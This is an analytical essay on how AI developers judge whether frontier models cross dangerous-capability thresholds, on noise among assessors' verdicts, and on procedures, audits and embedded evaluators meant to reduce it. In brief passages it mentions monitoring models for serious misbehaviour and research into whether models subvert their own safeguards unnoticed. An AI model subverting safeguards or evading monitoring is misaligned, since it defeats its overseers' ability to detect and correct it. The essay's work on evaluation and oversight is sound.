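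The companies' later releases were more alike than they first appear. OpenAI justified releasing Astra despite the Critical verdict by pointing to the model's better behaviour and to closer monitoring. It reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It also added monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools. But according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public could use Astra's cyber abilities only for defensive work such as checking code. OpenAI blocked exploit creation and planned to give trusted users access to more advanced functions later.

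Anthropic similarly divided access, offering Fable to the public with safeguards and Mythos to vetted users. A table that listed Astra as "released" and Mythos as "restricted" would make the companies look more different than they were.

Google DeepMind has applied its cybersecurity alert level to a long series of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it first, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was still at that level in August 2025. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the newer model had also reached the alert level but not the threshold. Models can evidently improve a great deal between the alert level and the threshold, which leaves assessors considerable room to disagree about how close each one is to the threshold.

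### Whether the reports support the verdicts

Readers can explain such differences only if companies say how they used the evidence to classify their models. In June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that companies usually didn't explain this. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or clearly outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, but did not explain why the model was still below the High threshold. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro for biology but published only six multiple-choice results and did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic listed many test thresholds without explaining what most of them meant or which ones determined the classification.

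The critique also gave examples of poor elicitation. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods and raised one score from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its own result on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to 0.72 by allowing several attempts. The author admits picking striking examples, so they don't show how large the typical error was. But even a much smaller error could make two equally capable models look very different.

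Newer reports address some of this. In the ChatGPT agent report, OpenAI explained why it had changed its classification, compared several scores with experts' scores, and warned that its error ranges might be too narrow. Google DeepMind's report on Deep Think gave the number of cyber tasks solved at each level of difficulty and a separate verdict for each threshold. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that Google DeepMind sets thresholds by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and which abilities that would require.

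In their model reports, developers still rarely state what evidence would have led them to the opposite verdict. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* called for more openness where reporting was limited. Developers have good reason to keep some of the missing detail secret. Google DeepMind, for example, withheld its biological attack scenarios to prevent misuse.

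The complaint about elicitation has also persisted. In one biological design test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1. The outside reviewers estimated that human participants had received two to ten times more resources. A larger budget might have raised the model's score, so they asked Anthropic to publish results at several budgets.

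Part of the original criticism no longer applies. OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent relied on safeguards, so OpenAI did not have to prove that the model lacked dangerous abilities. Readers now need equally good evidence that the safeguards work. The criticism remains largely valid for verdicts that a model is still below a threshold, such as Anthropic's on novel weapons.

### How much the rules and facts explain

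| Difference | Explained by rules and facts | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels for biology in 2025 | Each framework had its own categories | Very little |
| Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 was more capable | Little, though the trial was imprecise |
| ChatGPT agent treated as High, o3 not | The agent was better at searching and combining sources | Why the line fell between them |
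| GPT-5.5 public, Mythos Preview restricted | Different rules, and possibly some difference in ability | Different views of the benefits and dangers of access |
| Astra public, Mythos 5.1 for vetted users | Astra's blocked functions, and Fable as Anthropic's public version | Little |

Rules and facts can explain most of the difference in three of these five cases. If they explain about half of it in the other two, roughly a fifth of the total difference is unexplained. This is a very rough estimate from a few well-known cases, and a different selection could give a much higher or lower figure.

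Most of the remaining differences may not be noise. Anthropic and OpenAI could have assessed the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 identically and still disagreed about who should have access, for reasons such as values and commercial interests. OpenAI's treatment of o3 and ChatGPT agent is the most likely example of noise, because the same company applied the same threshold to two models with similar scores. But OpenAI considered both models close to the threshold, where a small difference in judgement can change the classification.

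Noise can also make companies look more consistent than they are. If one company's rule, applied correctly, would lead to a stricter verdict than another's, a mistake by either company could make the two verdicts match, and readers comparing the published results would see no discrepancy.

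## Procedures that reduce arbitrary variation

To remove noise, a developer has to change how its own assessors reach a verdict, because comparing companies' published verdicts can only reveal some of it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call such changes decision hygiene because, like hand-washing, they prevent harm without anyone knowing which harm they prevented. No developer appears to have published a test of these changes on threshold determinations, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as forensic science, medicine and wargaming.

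### Writing verdicts before talking

The easiest procedure is to have each assessor read the file alone and write down a probability, a verdict and the reasons before anyone discusses the model. Someone then shows the group all the answers at once, the group discusses them, and the assessors can revise what they wrote.

This mainly reduces occasion noise in the group's verdict. If the first speaker sways the others, the same five people could reach different verdicts depending on who speaks first. Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a similar effect in 2006 with about 14,000 people, who listened to unknown songs online and downloaded the ones they liked. The researchers divided those who could see earlier downloads into eight separate groups, and a song could be a hit in one group and fail in another. Safety assessors rely on more than taste, so they may influence one another less.

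Umpires in professional wargames have a similar problem, because they must judge whether a player's plan would have worked. Epstein describes a method in which everyone estimates the odds separately, then reveals their estimates at the same time. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median estimate, and someone records how far apart the estimates were.

The choice between median and mean can change a verdict. Suppose five assessors estimate that a model would enable 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 out of 100 beginners to complete a hazardous task, and the threshold is 35. The model crosses the threshold if the group uses the mean, which is 38, but not if it uses the median, which is 30. The median protects the group from one careless answer, but it also ignores how high the estimate of 90 is, which would be a serious mistake if that assessor had noticed something the others missed. The group should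 therefore hear the reasons for extreme answers before it calculates either figure.

Recording the spread of ratings is useful, but it doesn't show which verdicts are reliable. When Epstein had a panel of four AI judges rate the same actions, the spread didn't predict which rulings another adjudicator would overturn. The spread might be more informative with human raters, but a developer shouldn't assume a verdict is reliable because five colleagues gave similar numbers.

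Giving a separate verdict takes each assessor perhaps an extra hour. The written record may be a bigger drawback for a company, because it could be embarrassing if two of the five assessors had flagged a model that later caused harm.

### How much averaging helps

If several assessors estimate the same quantity, their average is usually more accurate than one person's estimate. How much more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose n assessors have equally variable errors, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is the variance of one assessor's error multiplied by:

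r + (1 − r) / n

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors and dividing by n². Expanding the square gives n squares of individual errors, each equal on average to the variance, and n × (n − 1) products of two people's errors, each equal on average to r times the variance.

With five assessors and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance to 60% of its original value but the standard deviation only to 77%. The table shows how much of one assessor's standard deviation remains after averaging.

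| Assessors | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| 5 | 45% | 63% | 77% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 57% | 74% | 91% |
| 20 | 22% | 54% | 72% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 71% | 89% |

Five assessors whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 do better than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A company with five assessors should therefore try to make their errors less alike before it adds a sixth. Writing verdicts separately removes the correlation that comes from discussion, but not the correlation that comes from reading the same misleading test result or having learned the job from the same colleagues. To reduce the latter, the company needs assessors with different training, and some of them should read the raw transcripts instead of a summary.

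### Majority vote or any flag

When a panel votes on whether to release a model, the rule for counting votes can matter more than the number of assessors. Suppose five assessors, working independently, each miss a real threshold crossing 30% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. Under majority rule, the panel misses a crossing only if at least three members do, which happens about 16% of the time. If one flag is enough, the panel misses a crossing only if all five members do, which happens about 0.2% of the time, but a single mistaken member can then cause a false alarm, and the panel raises one for about 41% of safe models.

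The last two columns of the table give the chance that two such panels would reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

| Rule | Misses a crossing | False alarm | Panels disagree: crossed | Panels disagree: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 30% | 10% | 42% | 18% |
| Majority (three flags) | 16% | 0.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Two flags | 3% | 8% | 6% | 15% |
| Any flag | 0.2% | 41% | 0.5% | 48% |

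The any-flag rule catches nearly every dangerous model, but its verdicts on safe models are almost as arbitrary as coin tosses. Majority rule hardly ever restricts a safe model, but it misses one dangerous model in six, and which ones it misses depends on who is on the panel.

A company has to trade one kind of error against the other, so it has to decide how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have really crossed the threshold. Majority rule would miss 1.6 of them on average and wrongly restrict about one safe model. The any-flag rule would miss almost none but wrongly restrict 37 safe models. Of the three panel rules in the table, majority rule does the least expected harm if a missed crossing is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two flags is best between 5 and about 100 times, and the any-flag rule is best above that.

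Most missed crossings will not lead to a catastrophe, but a missed crossing can still be far worse on average than a false alarm. If one missed crossing in 1,000 leads to a disaster 100,000 times as bad as the needless delay from a false alarm, the average missed crossing is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the any-flag and two-flag rules are about equally good. Requiring two flags seems better in practice, because a company that has to restrict four safe models in ten under the any-flag rule will probably start appointing assessors who rarely flag anything.

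These figures depend heavily on the assessors' errors being independent. Suppose that 15% of real crossings produce misleading test results that fool all five assessors, and that their other misses are independent. Each assessor still misses 30% of crossings overall, but the panel now misses 15% under the any-flag rule instead of 0.2%, because no voting rule can catch a crossing that all five miss. Under majority rule, the panel misses 19%.

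Some companies might prefer to have a single flag trigger a second review instead of deciding the outcome. A second panel that reads the same file and decides by majority would clear about 16% of the dangerous models, which would remove most of the benefit of letting a single flag decide. The second review helps much more if it includes new tests.

### Worked reference cases

Assessors who agree about a model may still give it different scores because they use the scale differently. A company can reduce this variation, known as level noise, by giving them several past or fictional case files, each with an agreed score and a written explanation. The assessors then decide whether the new model is more or less dangerous than each reference case, which is easier than choosing a score without any comparison.

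The best-known evidence comes from mock jurors who awarded punitive damages in dollars. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that noise made up 94% of the variance in the awards. The share fell to 49% when the analysts used only each juror's ranking of the cases. The jurors agreed much more about which company had behaved worse than about how many dollars to award. Agreement among the *FUSE* experts also rose once the researchers stretched one expert's scores to cover the full scale.

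Reference cases can also reduce pattern noise if their explanations show how much weight to give each kind of evidence. But they don't remove all noise, since it still accounted for half of the variance in the jurors' rankings.

A mistake in scoring the reference cases will move everyone's verdicts in the same direction. The cases also become outdated quickly. A case file from 2025 may be of little use for judging a model that solves every test in it, so the company would need to add new cases every few months and have people from outside the original group check them.

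### Judging the parts before the whole

An assessor impressed by a model's answers on virology may also rate its laboratory advice and planning more generously. Psychologists call this a halo effect. To limit it, assessors can score each component separately, ideally from separate files, before anyone gives an overall verdict. Assigning different components to different people works even better.

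Employers have tested the idea with structured job interviews, in which the interviewer asks set questions about separate qualities and scores each before forming an overall opinion. According to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, someone choosing between two candidates after such interviews picks the better one 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% after ordinary interviews. The improvement is modest, and it is in accuracy, which depends on bias as well as noise.

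Averaging component scores removes less noise when their errors are correlated. If an assessor scores four components with 20 points of independent noise in each, the average has 10 points of noise. If the halo effect makes the errors correlate at 0.5, the average has about 16. This procedure reduces pattern noise by limiting the halo effect, which leads different assessors to favour different models.

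Averaging suits some threshold questions badly, however. Making a weapon requires every step to succeed, so a model that is excellent at four steps but useless at the fifth may add little danger. Assessors would multiply the probabilities of the steps, which magnifies small disagreements. If one assessor gives each of five steps an 80% chance of success and another gives each 70%, their overall estimates are 33% and 17%. Separate scores are still useful because they show where the assessors differ, but the company shouldn't expect them to make the final number less noisy.

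### Fixing the rule before the results arrive

If assessors decide what counts as alarming only after they see the results, each can set a different standard. A company can prevent this by writing down in advance which results would mean a model has crossed the threshold, which would mean it hasn't, and what it will do if the evidence conflicts. The 16-person survey at Anthropic would have been easier to interpret if the company had decided beforehand how many positive answers were enough.

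*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. As part of the standard, developers would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they had registered these conditions in advance.

Evidence from medicine suggests that advance commitments change conclusions. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed over the same years. The result probably has more to do with bias than noise, since researchers who can choose an outcome late tend to choose a favourable one.

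Epstein's crisis exercise measures occasion noise more directly, because two AI judges ruled on every action twice. When they set the difficulty of each action freely, they changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes on the second run. When they started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, they changed 3% to 6%. Epstein expected a reduction, since a shared starting point limits how far judges can drift, and warns that results might differ when grading other AI work. The reduction is still impressive given that the judges were free to depart from the rulebook.

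Nobody can list every danger in advance, which is partly why Anthropic gave up fixed tests. A developer that can't set a score in advance can still set the standard of proof, who decides and what questions they must answer. The standard of proof would settle, for instance, whether a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold is enough.

### Keeping the launch away from the assessors

An approaching launch date may affect how assessors read an ambiguous result, even though it has no bearing on what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that many in-house teams and outside evaluators work under intense time pressure because companies publish model reports on aggressive commercial schedules. If assessors evaluate one model in a quiet month and another two days before a launch, the difference in pressure creates occasion noise, and it also creates bias if the pressure always favours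 release.

In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The researchers falsely told them that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a suspect. Four of the five changed their decision. Forensic laboratories have since developed procedures in which a case manager withholds such information and the examiner records an opinion on the prints before learning more.

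A developer could have a case manager outside the product team give assessors the technical evidence but withhold the planned release date, the expected revenue and any news of a rival's launch. After the assessors had recorded their verdict on capability, the people who make the release decision would openly consider the commercial facts along with the safeguards.

Complete secrecy isn't realistic, since most employees know roughly when the next model is due. Secrecy also takes time that companies are reluctant to give. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. The company could reduce the pressure further by promising assessors a minimum number of days whatever the schedule. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting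 the results, which would at least let outsiders see when the time was far too short.

### Delphi and performance weighting

Organisations that regularly ask experts about uncertain risks often combine several of these procedures. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously in writing. A coordinator sends them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they answer again. The process usually takes two or three rounds. Anonymity lets a junior specialist contradict a senior one, and the written reasons help experts notice when they have read the question differently.

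In a 2001 review, Rowe and Wright counted the studies that had compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over fully to specialists judging an AI model.

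Agreement after several rounds can come from conformity as well as learning. Epstein cites a Delphi study in which 16 experts agreed on 29 of 40 features of a good crisis exercise after three rounds, but the study couldn't establish whether they were right. A developer should keep the first-round answers, because only they show how much the experts differed before they influenced one another.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their reporting standard with an invented example of eight experts using a Delphi process. Because the example is invented, it is not evidence that any developer has used such a process.

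Performance-weighted methods give more influence to experts who have proved accurate. In Roger Cooke's version, the best known, each expert answers questions whose true answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. The expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke's method scores how often the ranges contain the true answer and how narrow they are, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts who score badly enough get no weight.

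Suppose three experts put the chance of a threshold crossing at 10%, 30% and 80%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 40%. If the experts instead get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 based on their performance on questions with known answers, it is 23%. Performance weighting can remove much of the level noise from a habitually extreme assessor, and some bias. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested it on 33 professional studies by calculating weights from some of the questions with known answers and checking them on the rest. It did better than equal weighting in most of the studies.

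For AI, suitable questions might cover completed trials whose results are not yet published. Experts could have gained or lost weight based on their predictions for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where success rates were far lower than the forecasts. But good questions are scarce, and luck has a large effect on scores when there are few questions. With ten questions, an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight right. Skill at forecasting laboratory trials may also be weak evidence of skill at judging cyberattacks.

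A full exercise of either kind can take weeks. OpenAI reached its first public verdict on Astra after a few days of tests. That would have been enough time for two quick Delphi rounds but not for building a set of test questions, so the company would need to score its regular assessors between releases.

### Reporting standards and audits

Published proposals for better oversight cover some of these procedures, though their main purpose is usually transparency. Under STREAM, developers would report how much human graders agreed, how an automated grader compared with them, and any notable disagreements over what the results meant. A developer that followed the standard would reveal some of its noise for the first time. But McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not of the tests or conclusions, so a developer could comply fully even if it asked only one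 person for a verdict.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar record of who carried out an evaluation, what they examined and how, what access and incentives they had, and how the work was reviewed. It scores 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine features, each on a scale of 0 to 2, and finds an average of 0.86. The lowest averages were 0.15 for integrity, meaning how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 0.35 for access. Readers need these details to tell whether two evaluators disagreed about the same evidence or saw different evidence.

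*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. Level 1, a limited review of a particular system, corresponds to the best current practice. At Level 2, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 would rule out significant deception by the company, but neither it nor Level 3 is feasible yet. A higher level makes the auditor less likely to have the facts wrong, but it doesn't show whether another auditor with the same facts would reach the same conclusion.

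The proposal addresses one way companies could exploit noise. If auditors differ and a company can choose among them, it can look for one who will approve the model. Suppose each auditor independently misses a real threshold crossing 30% of the time. A company that consults three auditors then has a 66% chance of finding one who clears a dangerous model, and an 83% chance if it consults five. Standard terms of engagement could prevent this, as could a rule that the company must publish the verdict of every auditor it consults.

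A company can also set up an internal audit department that reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of work for such a department, including audits of the models and audits of how the company makes decisions. Model audits give the most direct information about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, go out of date quickly and can hold up releases. Decision audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer. A noise audit would fit well among the decision audits, because internal auditors could run it between launches with staff who already have access to the secret evidence. The auditors would still work for the company, so an outside organisation should check their choice of cases.

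### Reviews of a finished argument

The 200 or more Anthropic employees who see each full risk report may uncover mistakes, but their verdicts aren't independent because they read the company's conclusion before forming their own. Anthropic could learn much more with little extra effort by giving 20 of them only the evidence and collecting their probability estimates before they see the conclusion.

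Outside reviews have the same limitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmation of the developer's own work from robustness assessments, in which an outsider applies different methods. Confirmation can include rerunning tests whose results were close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time because chance is most likely to change the verdict in those cases. Robustness assessments are more independent. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has commissioned outside teams to evaluate particular abilities using their own methods. The results can be hard to compare because, as the forum notes, assessors design their studies inconsistently in the absence of technical standards.

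METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports serve mostly to confirm Anthropic's own judgments. For its review of the first sabotage report, METR received the full report and a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also had a draft of the internal review when it assessed the report on automated research in spring 2026. These documents probably helped METR find weak points, but METR also knew two sets of Anthropic's opinions before giving its own.

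For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR applied one process to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. Using one process makes the four companies easier to compare, because if METR is unusually strict, it is strict with all of them. The process doesn't show how strict METR is, since no second organisation assessed the same models in the same way.

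### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

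Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. If it succeeds, disagreements between METR and Anthropic will be much better evidence of noise than earlier ones, because differences in access will explain less of them. But the arrangement doesn't yet guarantee comparable verdicts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and safeguards, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A partner investing that much may find it harder to be independent than a nonprofit that accepts no payment.

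OpenAI chose four organisations in November, and each is answering a different question.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of later models, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
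| Goodfire | What the internal workings of models reveal during training |

OpenAI and the assessors provided the descriptions, most of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Dividing the work this way lets scarce experts cover more ground. But if Apollo Research reported a serious problem and Transluce did not, nobody could attribute the difference to noise. Goodfire's findings are also primarily for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than a second judge.

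The conditions of embedded assessments also vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project for which OpenAI approves the staff. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a board committee will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

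In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction matters when assessors judge a threshold determination, because much of the reasoning behind it may exist only in conversations.

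The table brings these arrangements together. A verdict is blind if the second assessor forms it before learning the company's.

| Arrangement | Second verdict on the same question | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, audit cards | No | |
| Assurance levels (proposed) | Possibly, from one auditor | Not normally, since auditors check the company's claims |
| Internal audit (proposed) | Only if the board orders it | Could be |
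| Anthropic's internal circulation | Comments, not separate verdicts | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Yes | No |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Possible, but not promised | Could be |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | |

Of the current arrangements discussed here, only METR's reviews regularly produce a second verdict on a question the developer has also answered, and METR knows the developer's verdict when it gives its own. Anthropic could easily correct this at its next threshold determination. METR and Anthropic's assessors would read the same file, each give a third party a written probability, and see the other's answer only after both had submitted. The two organisations could keep the evidence secret and publish only the probabilities.

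### Gaming and locked-in bias

Strict procedures can make decisions worse if a company learns to satisfy the procedure without reducing the danger. A developer that knows that a score of 60% will require expensive safeguards has an incentive to score 59%, for instance by limiting the testers' time. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests so that its diesel cars would pass. Staufer and colleagues warn that AI companies have strong incentives of the same kind, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the risk that audits become a checkbox exercise.

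Rules should be specific, because breaches of vague rules are harder to detect. The company shouldn't let the team that trains a model see the test questions, and an outside organisation could hold some of them back. The company can also fix the amount of elicitation in advance so that nobody can lower a score by putting in less effort.

Locked-in bias is harder to deal with. Suppose a rule clears every model that scores below 60%, but models are dangerous from 50% up. The rule will clear every dangerous model that scores in between, and all the assessors will agree. Without the rule, some assessors might have acted on their doubts and caught a few. Reducing noise would then have removed the only protection against a badly chosen threshold.

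Defenders of rules reply that consistent mistakes are easier to find and correct. This is true for insurers, who find out within a few years if they have been charging too little. It is much less reassuring for decisions about dangerous AI capabilities, where the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

As a compromise, the company could fix the procedure but allow exceptions to the result. Assessors would write separate verdicts, use the same reference cases and apply a rule fixed in advance. They could then override the rule if they gave a written reason. Epstein's AI judges could similarly adjust the rulebook's number, and their rulings were still far steadier than when they judged freely. The company could make it easier to override towards caution than towards release. For example, one senior assessor could be enough to override towards caution, while overriding towards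 release would take four out of five. This would deliberately bias decisions somewhat towards caution, and every exception would bring back some noise. If overrides became common, or nearly all came from the same person, the company would know that either the rule or the way people used it needed changing.
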